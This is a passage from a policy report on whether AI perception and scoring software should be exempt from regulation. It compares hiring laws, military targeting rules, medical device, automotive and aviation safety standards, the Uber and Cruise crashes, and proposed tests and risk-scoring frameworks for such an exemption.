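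Colorado's law covers a tool even when there is human review. Someone who receives an adverse decision can request a review. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and main factors. But the organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants can correct false personal data, such as a wrong employment date, but this provision gives them no right to correct the score.

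Developers have duties too. They must tell the organisations that use their software about its intended uses, known limitations and the categories of training data, as far as they know them. A company that designs a component for such a system also counts as a developer. But an encoder's maker doesn't count as one if someone builds the encoder into a covered system without the maker's knowledge, so a fault could still come from a company that owes the user no explanation.

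The law covers only education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Policing isn't on the list, so a face match that leads to an arrest appears not to be covered. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a model that scores benefit claims for likely fraud might be exempt, even if it affects who receives money.

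### New York City's weighting test

New York City has the oldest of the three American rules. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's implementing rule, at least one of these must be true:

- The employer relies only on the software's score, label or ranking.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
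- The employer uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including human judgement.

The rule covers early screening even if a person makes the final hiring decision. Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using a screening tool, have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, and publish a summary of the results.

The audit compares how often each group succeeds. In one of the city's examples, software selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the most selected group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an "impact ratio" of about 0.84. For software that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

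The weighting test is easy to get around. The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 34% and two other criteria 33% each, but not if all three have equal weight and the employer doesn't use the score to overrule the others.

But a score with equal weight can determine who gets the job. Suppose an employer averages marks out of ten for a written test, an interview and the software's assessment of the CV. Most candidates get 7 or 8 from the human assessors, whereas the software's marks range from 1 to 10. Candidate A gets 8, 8 and 3, for an average of 6.3. Candidate B gets 7, 7 and 9, for an average of 7.7. B wins, although A did better on both human assessments. The employer could argue that the software's mark counted no more than the other two, but A would have won without it.

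### How many employers opted out?

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law applies to them, and few have said that it does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have sent notices by email, and some may have decided that their software fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties because they describe its role differently.

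In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. That software doesn't always score applicants, so the gap doesn't measure evasion. The 116 audits they found were often incomplete. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination, and most of the audits reported no ratio that low. But many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and the researchers showed that including those applicants could have pushed many tools below 0.8.

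In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same group. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency.

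The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. That is a serious weakness, because a rejected applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has since become more aggressive in enforcement generally. This may eventually give employers more reason to classify their tools honestly.

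### One CV scorer under four rules

Suppose a vendor sells a model that scores each of 1,000 job applicants from 0 to 100. The table compares three ways an employer might use it, assuming each law covers the employer and the applicants.

| Use of the score | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below 60 | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
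| A recruiter interviews the top 50 and never opens the other applications | Probably applies, because the score settles nearly every rejection | Probably applies, because nobody reviews the other 950 | Applies | Applies |
| A trained recruiter studies every application and gives the score the same weight as two other criteria | Probably doesn't apply, unless the score usually settles the result | Doesn't apply | Applies if the score affects who advances | Doesn't apply, unless the score overrules other evidence |

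In all three rows, the model has the same accuracy and any bias in it is the same, and it is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The four rules give the same result when the employer hands the decision to software. They give different results when a person takes part, which is the situation supporters of an exemption usually have in mind.

A rule could reasonably treat the last row more lightly, because a recruiter who studies every application may rescue good candidates whom the model misjudged. That review takes the employer about 67 hours, at four minutes an application. But the vendor can't know which row a customer will choose. If the vendor's duty to test the model depends on the customer's habits, the vendor may sell an untested model to every customer.

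### Which weapons count as autonomous

The US Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it but doesn't have to approve each attack.

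A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, and rank the ones already selected.

Both kinds of weapon require rigorous testing, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The exceptions include certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks.

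Target recognition software can occupy any of three positions. A model might label objects in drone footage and give one vehicle a score of 0.92 for "missile launcher".

- On an analyst's screen at headquarters, the model gives advice and isn't part of a weapon. The directive doesn't cover it, though other military rules on testing and AI may.
- On an armed drone whose operator must select each target, the model is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive requires testing but normally no senior review.
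- On a drone that fires at anything scoring above 0.90, the same model is part of an autonomous weapon.

The directive therefore requires testing of a recognition model inside a weapon even if a person selects the target, so it doesn't exempt perception as such. The gap concerns software outside the weapon that can influence the choice of target, such as an intelligence tool. A missile's operator may receive coordinates from a headquarters where analysts relied heavily on such a tool's score, and the missile would still do exactly what the operator intended.

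### Should the rules cover military advice?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for binding limits on autonomous weapons since 2021. It has also raised concerns about software that only advises. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Zhou and Greipl argue that such tools should support human decisions, not replace them. Bo and Dorsey warn in *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024) that debate has focused on autonomous weapons while armies adopt largely unregulated decision-support tools, which can speed up attacks at the expense of civilians.

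In the best-known example, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had rated Gaza residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The magazine's anonymous intelligence sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine's account is right, Lavender fits the definition of a perception-only system, since it produced a score and people did everything else.

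As with gun alerts in schools, most alerts can be wrong when real targets are rare. Imagine a district with 10,000 buildings, of which 50 are military. A model that detects 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 45 military buildings and about 100 civilian ones, so fewer than a third of its alerts will be correct. An officer who knew this would investigate an alert before acting on it, but one who knew only that the model was "99% accurate" might not.

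Defenders of the current rules reply that the laws of war already govern every attack, whatever software the attacker used. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders can also be responsible for failing to prevent crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about. Defenders argue that the law places these obligations on people, and that calling a database or a recognition model a weapon would only make the obligations less clear.

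There is also a humanitarian argument for decision support. Software that compares many sources might find a hospital that a tired analyst overlooked, and slow approval procedures could keep that software from the people who need it. Rules broad enough to cover all advice might also cover maps and weather forecasts.

These are good arguments against treating advisory software as an autonomous weapon, but they don't show that the software needs no testing. An officer can verify a target properly only if they know how often the model is wrong and which objects it confuses. Criminal liability is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an honest and reasonable mistake generally isn't a war crime. If everyone reasonably trusted a faulty model, perhaps nobody would be criminally responsible. OQ's bank had a similar problem, since it had to answer for a score it couldn't explain.

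### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has made this dispute more urgent. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). During the war, Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams can work at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the school.

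The cause of the strike is much less certain. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

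These explanations could overlap. A recognition model might correctly match a building to an old military record and still mislead an officer if the building had since become a school. Testing the model on labelled photographs wouldn't reveal that fault, but checking the date of the record might. Or people may have chosen the target without significant help from a model, in which case better oversight of perception software wouldn't have prevented the deaths.

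If a person did approve the target, Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior review of the advisory software, even if that person relied on it heavily. To establish whether the model contributed, investigators would need its outputs, the age of its data and a record of who checked them.

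## How do medical, vehicle and aviation rules treat perception software?

Doctors, drivers and pilots relied on instruments long before neural networks existed, so their regulators have already had to decide how much testing to require of equipment that only informs a person. They mostly base that decision on what could happen if the information is wrong. A person's ability to step in can reduce the testing required but rarely eliminates it. American medical law comes closest to a real exemption for advisory software, but that exemption excludes software that reads images.

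### The American exemption stops at images

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress removed some advisory software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
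- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A tumour detector fails the first criterion even if it only draws a box on a scan and a radiologist decides everything else. In one of its examples, the FDA says it doesn't intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a recommended diagnosis. If the same software also analyses the image to produce those findings, it remains a regulated device.

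The exemption therefore depends on the software's inputs as well as its outputs. A model that scores typed medical records is just as perception-only as a tumour detector, but it can be exempt. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, whereas repeated readings from a continuous monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Purpose matters too, since software that analyses a retina to unlock a door isn't a medical device.

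A plausible reason for this division is that a doctor can usually follow an argument from a patient's age, smoking and blood pressure to a risk of heart disease, while a radiologist looking at the same scan as the software can't retrace how millions of learned parameters turned its pixels into a score.

Software that works only from a patient's records isn't always exempt. If it detects possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm, it is a device. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. In another example, software suggests non-urgent follow-up options after a mammogram for a trained professional to review. It is still a device because its developer hasn't adequately disclosed its inputs, its validation data or the variables behind each recommendation. Even exempt software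 must therefore come with some of the documentation that a broader exemption might remove.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce its requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy covers, for example, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

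Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software as a more expansive reading of the exemption, and note that the agency made the changes without seeking public comment. But Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), doesn't consider it a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Very little changed for image analysis. The American College of Radiology reads the update as confirming that any software that analyses medical images to generate diagnostic recommendations is subject to FDA oversight.

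### A request to exempt radiology software

In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for an exemption close to the one this report considers. Most radiology software reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Harrison.ai asked the FDA to waive this step, under certain conditions, for four types of software that detect, diagnose, analyse or triage findings in medical images. Manufacturers would have assessed each product's risks themselves and planned how to monitor it after sale.

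Harrison.ai argued that slow regulation also harms patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It blames regulation for this low use of AI. The company would profit from looser regulation, but a shortage of radiologists is a real harm to weigh against the benefits of review.

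The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency had examined every application cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put all of them on hold at some point, partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results. Many came from manufacturers that already had authorisation for a similar product. This record weakens the argument that a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product alone, although a hold doesn't show that a product would have hurt anyone.

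The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe. The FDA replied that a patient's true condition may not become clear until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a true alert from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA's objection applies even to attentive radiologists, because they can lack the evidence to catch the error.

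The Radiological Society of North America objected that the waiver would also have covered entirely new products, including those with novel architectures. The FDA suggested a more limited way to save time, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in advance how it expects to modify a product and how it will test each modification. Once the plan is approved, changes within it don't need a new clearance. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so review evidently doesn't keep all such software off the market.

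### Europe's Rule 11 and the international scheme

The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Under the previous rules, most stand-alone software was in class I, according to Sidley's *Software as Medical Device* (2019).

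EU medical device rules can cover software that doesn't control anything. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised 2025) lists as an example a smartwatch app that sends an alarm when it recognises an irregular heartbeat.

The rules sometimes even put software in a higher class for perceiving than for acting. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* describes an example from the same guidance, in which software controls a laser scanner and analyses the images for melanoma, a skin cancer. The scanner is in class IIa, and software that only controlled it would be too. This software is in class III because it also provides information for diagnosing cancer.

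The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a scheme in 2014 that categorizes software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much weight the software's information carries. Category IV software has the greatest potential impact.

| Patient's situation | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information informs clinical management |
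|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses a stroke from a scan would be in category IV. If it only helped doctors decide which patient needed attention first, it might be in category III. This scheme lowers a tool's rating more for leaving the decision to a doctor than Rule 11 does, since Rule 11 puts any software that provides information for such decisions in class IIa or higher. But a less influential tool for a critical condition can rank as high as a diagnostic tool for a minor one.

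The EU may relax its rule on medical software. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that several current requirements are stricter than the risks justify. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), some software would move to a lower class and no longer need an independent assessment. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts little change, because almost all medical software would stay in at least class IIa. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in March 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) summarised it.

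Covington points out that a lower device class could also take some medical AI out of the AI Act's high-risk tier, because that tier depends on independent assessment too.

### How a camera inherits a car's safety level

Car makers use the ISO 26262 standard to manage malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate a possible malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity goes up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure goes up to E4, for situations that arise very often. Controllability goes up to C3, for hazards where fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

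When all three ratings are at least 1, their sum gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a lane-keeping system steers a car into oncoming traffic because its camera software mistakes a strip of road repair for a lane marking. A head-on crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3, and cars use two-way roads constantly, so the exposure is E4. The level then depends on how easily the driver can correct the steering.

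- Fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm: 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, level D
- Between 90% and 99% could: 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, level C
- At least 99% could: 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, level B

A driver who can intervene lowers the level by one or two steps, but a crash that could kill people on ordinary roads still requires level B. The requirement disappears only if practically everyone can control the hazard (C0 in the standard). The manufacturer could also move from D to B by limiting how hard the system can turn the wheel, without improving the camera software.

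Engineers next write a safety goal, such as preventing the car from leaving its lane unintentionally, and assign its level to every part that could violate it. If the steering controller relies on the camera software, that software inherits the level even though it doesn't steer the car. The standard allows engineers to split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each developed to level B. This split is hard to justify for two neural networks trained on the same photographs, because both may fail on the same road repair.

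Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied this method to a camera network that outputs only a list of objects or a labelled image. They rated delayed detection C3 because a driver wouldn't have time to take over, and false obstacles that trigger a wrong manoeuvre C2 because a driver might regain control. They also note that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly mention neural networks.

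### Misperception without a fault

A neural network that processes camera images can run exactly as designed, on working hardware, and still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 26262 doesn't cover such cases well because nothing has malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system's intended design isn't good enough for the situation or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

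Developers look for conditions that trigger errors, such as low sun, spray or unusual clothing. The standard classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. If testing reveals that the system misses pedestrians in spray, the developers can improve it or stop it from operating in spray. They also have to argue that few hazardous situations remain undiscovered, which is much harder because they can't count situations they haven't thought of.

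This is close to looking for misaligned perception, and developers can do it without asking whether the network has goals. Pavlitska and colleagues consider another document, ISO PAS 8800, to be the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. It recommends measures such as robustness testing and redundancy.

### When duties depend on who drives

The engineering body SAE International classifies cars by who does the driving. At Level 0, the driver does all the driving, although the car may give warnings or intervene briefly. Level 1 assists with steering or speed and Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over in the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

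SAE levels don't measure danger. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 even though it can brake hard without the driver's input, and its perception software may still need a high Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

Some legal duties nevertheless depend on the SAE level. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, companies had to report even minor crashes involving Levels 3 to 5 if property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. For Level 2, they had to report only more serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed or the car hit a pedestrian. California requires permits for testing or deploying cars at Level 3 and above, but not at Level 2. In Europe, both driver assistance and automated driving generally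 need approval before sale, under separate regulations.

A manufacturer could put the same camera network in a Level 2 car and a Level 4 taxi. US regulators would receive reports of minor collisions only for the taxis, although the same fault might appear sooner in the cars because there are far more of them. Drivers may also correct many of the network's errors before a crash, and crash reports don't include those corrections.

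### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed.

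| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
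| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was steadily crossing the road. When a classification lasted long enough to rebuild the record, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Its design also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

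Once the software recognised the emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. By then, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph.

The car could have braked in time if the software had predicted her path. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, based on the recorded speeds. Under Uber's own limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

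The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But the NTSB also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment and for relying on a human check without guarding against inattention, a well-known effect of automation.

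After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The original version would have passed a test of obstacle detection alone from 5.6 seconds before impact onwards. Its fatal weakness appeared only when unstable labels reached the code that predicted movement.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

The second case involved a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and didn't recognise that she was underneath. The taxi tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

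The taxi's software inferred a minor side impact, and its planning software responded sensibly by pulling over. The mistake was mostly in perception, but a rule requiring the taxi to stay still until someone had located the pedestrian could have prevented the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA and later paid penalties for the omission. Reporting requirements can expose a perception error only if companies describe what happened after it.

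### Aviation separates roles from consequences

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses AI levels that resemble SAE's. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 cooperates or collaborates with one, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) proposed guidance on Level 3 and accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026.

A camera system that highlights the runway for a pilot would normally be Level 1 in EASA's classification, and the agency's first proposed rules on AI would still cover it. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules apply to Levels 1 and 2 and include AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote them in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

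How much evidence a system needs also depends on how its failure could affect the aircraft, which is a separate and much older criterion. Regulators classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which usually means a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Software whose failure could be catastrophic needs level A, the strictest level of development assurance, while software with no effect on safety needs only level E.

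Cockpit displays show why the two scales must be separate. If both pilots' main displays show the same wrong tilt while the aircraft is in cloud, the pilots may steer it into the ground. Regulators treat this as potentially catastrophic, even though the displays don't control the aircraft. Two blank displays are less dangerous as long as the standby instrument works, because the pilots know they need to use it. An AI system that generated these displays could therefore have the lowest AI level and still need the highest level of assurance.

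### Where the methods stop working

None of these sectors exempts software just because it takes no action, but they differ in how far human involvement reduces the requirements. The FDA can exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can check, but not image analysis. ISO 26262, a car safety standard, lowers the required safety level if drivers can avoid harm. Aviation regulators also consider whether the crew would notice a failure and could cope with it, so a misleading display can count as worse than a blank one. Regulators or independent bodies review most diagnostic software and aircraft before sale, whereas American car makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and ISO 26262 is voluntary in the United States.

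All these ratings determine how much evidence developers need, but they don't measure how often a learned model is wrong. That is easiest to measure in medicine, because diagnostic errors are common enough to count. A trial such as MASAI can compare error rates among 100,000 women. Failures in cars and aircraft must be so rare that direct testing is impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would take more than 340 years to log those hours. A distribution shift could then make the result irrelevant, and retraining the model would mean repeating the tests.

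For ordinary software, engineers avoid this problem by tracing code to written requirements and checking that their tests run every part of it. That works poorly for a neural network, which runs the same lines of code for every photograph. One picture of an empty road can run nearly all the code without testing whether the network recognises a pedestrian. The network's behaviour depends on learned parameters, and no engineer wrote a requirement for each of them.

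The other traditional safeguard is redundancy, but learned models often make the same errors, so engineers have to measure how much the errors overlap before they can claim that a second detector makes the system safer.

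## Which tests could separate systems that can be exempted from those that cannot?

Regulators of medicine, cars and aircraft mostly ask what could happen if a product gives wrong information, but each deals with one kind of product. A general rule for exempting perception-only systems has to work across all of them, and someone usually has to apply it before anything has gone wrong. The rule could depend on whether the system acts, what its maker sells it for, how much it influences the outcome, how severe and reversible the resulting act is, or how many pipelines use the system. Different people learn these facts at different times.

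| Test | Who can apply it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system act? | The developer, or anyone who can see what the software connects to | Before sale, and again after each new connection |
| What is its intended purpose? | The developer, or a regulator who reads the advertising | Before sale |
| Does it influence the outcome? | The organisation using it | During a trial or in use |
| How severe and reversible is the act? | The organisation using it, or a developer that sells for a single purpose | Before use, and whenever the response changes |
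| How many pipelines share it? | The supplier, or nobody if anyone can download the model | After other companies have built products on it |

### How companies could game each test

A company can pass the first test by moving a few lines of code. For example, a company that sells a fire detector with an alarm could remove the alarm function and give customers a free script that does the same job. The product would no longer act, but nothing would change for the people in the building. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) warns that companies may split up or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid regulation, and that a model that poses little risk alone can become dangerous inside a larger pipeline. Paz argues this without data, so we don't know how often it happens.

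Providers can get around a purpose test by relabelling a system, for example by calling a "weapon detector" "object recognition for situational awareness". The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act partly prevent this. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. But this doesn't help when the system's use, honestly described, isn't on the list of high-risk uses, as with most weapon detectors.

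A vendor could game an influence test by replacing one fraud score with five sub-scores and recommending a weight of 15% for each. No single score would dominate the decision, but together they would make up 75% of it. An organisation can measure their combined influence by hiding the scores for a random sample of cases. If staff investigate 30% of high-scoring claims when they see the scores, but only 10% of equally high-scoring claims when they don't, the scores change what happens to at least one in five of those claimants. This comparison is better evidence of influence than how often staff agree with the software.

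*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related check for AI agents at banks. The bank would occasionally insert a harmless but wrong proposal and see whether the reviewer caught it. If approval records showed that people accepted nearly everything by reflex, the bank would classify the agent in a higher autonomy tier, even if its settings still required human approval. Schools could test the people who review gun alerts in the same way. Both methods need real users, so a developer can't complete them before it has a customer.

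The result of a severity test depends on which act it rates. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily someone can undo them. They class recommendations and escalations as fully reversible and the release of a payment as irreversible. A vendor could call a gun alert reversible, since it is an escalation and staff can cancel it. At Kenwood High School, staff canceled an alert, but police still handcuffed a student. The test therefore has to rate the worst act that an alert could plausibly cause, which requires tracing every step that follows the alert.

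The sharing test is the hardest to apply. A supplier can rename an encoder, retrain it slightly or license it through resellers, so ten products with the same fault appear to use ten models. The evidence behind the test is also disputed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis" that different systems built on the same components tend to exclude the same people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites work showing that outcomes can become more alike even when systems share only some components. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) presents the opposing view that using one algorithm throughout a field may not raise the risk of shutting some people out everywhere.

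Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, explains why measurement may not settle the dispute. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects. Suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong, and both are wrong on 3.25% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%, so the excess suggests a shared fault. But suppose a fifth of the cases are hard, and each model gets 40% of those wrong and 2.5% of the others. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both models will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025², or 3.25%, of cases. The same result can therefore come from a shared fault or from some cases being harder than others. A regulator could avoid this problem by counting the products that use an encoder, but the count wouldn't show that any of them does harm.

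### Frameworks that score risk

Several published frameworks combine tests like these into a score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), rates AI systems from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. One is "action authority", where read-only and advisory systems get the lowest score. Others include reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and "blast radius", meaning how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the system in the highest tier, whatever its other scores.

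Liu and colleagues' illustrative scores put software that only advises people in the highest tier, because it may handle sensitive medical or financial data. Agents that make purchases and payments are one tier lower, even though they can act. Their lower placement depends on a doubtful score. Liu and colleagues gave them 1 for action authority, although 3 on their scale means full authority to carry out transactions. A score of 3 would have put the payment agents in the highest tier too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

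ARC also doesn't reliably separate harmless perception tools from dangerous ones, but Liu and colleagues didn't design it for that. A weapon detector and a popular app that labels holiday photographs would probably both score 3 for blast radius, because the scale gives that score to public-facing systems.

*CORTEX* (2025) puts more weight on where people use a system. It recommends high values on all five of its contextual measures for face recognition in surveillance, a perception-only system, and moderate values on two of them for a public chatbot. These values are starting assumptions for organisations without audit data, so they reflect expert judgement rather than observed harm.

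Hsu and colleagues give their lowest autonomy tier to systems that can't act, but separately record data sensitivity and the range of people affected. Their proposal is a working draft, and one of their first research questions is how consistently different reviewers would classify the same system. Until someone answers that, two banks could in good faith give the same software different tiers.

### A formula for how failures spread

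Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate the expected loss from a single decision:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

In their invented example, a lender's model fails on 3% of applications, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. Failures lead to harm 85% of the time when the process is almost fully automated, compared with 15% when people review the larger loans.

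- Almost fully automated: 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application
- With human review: 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per application

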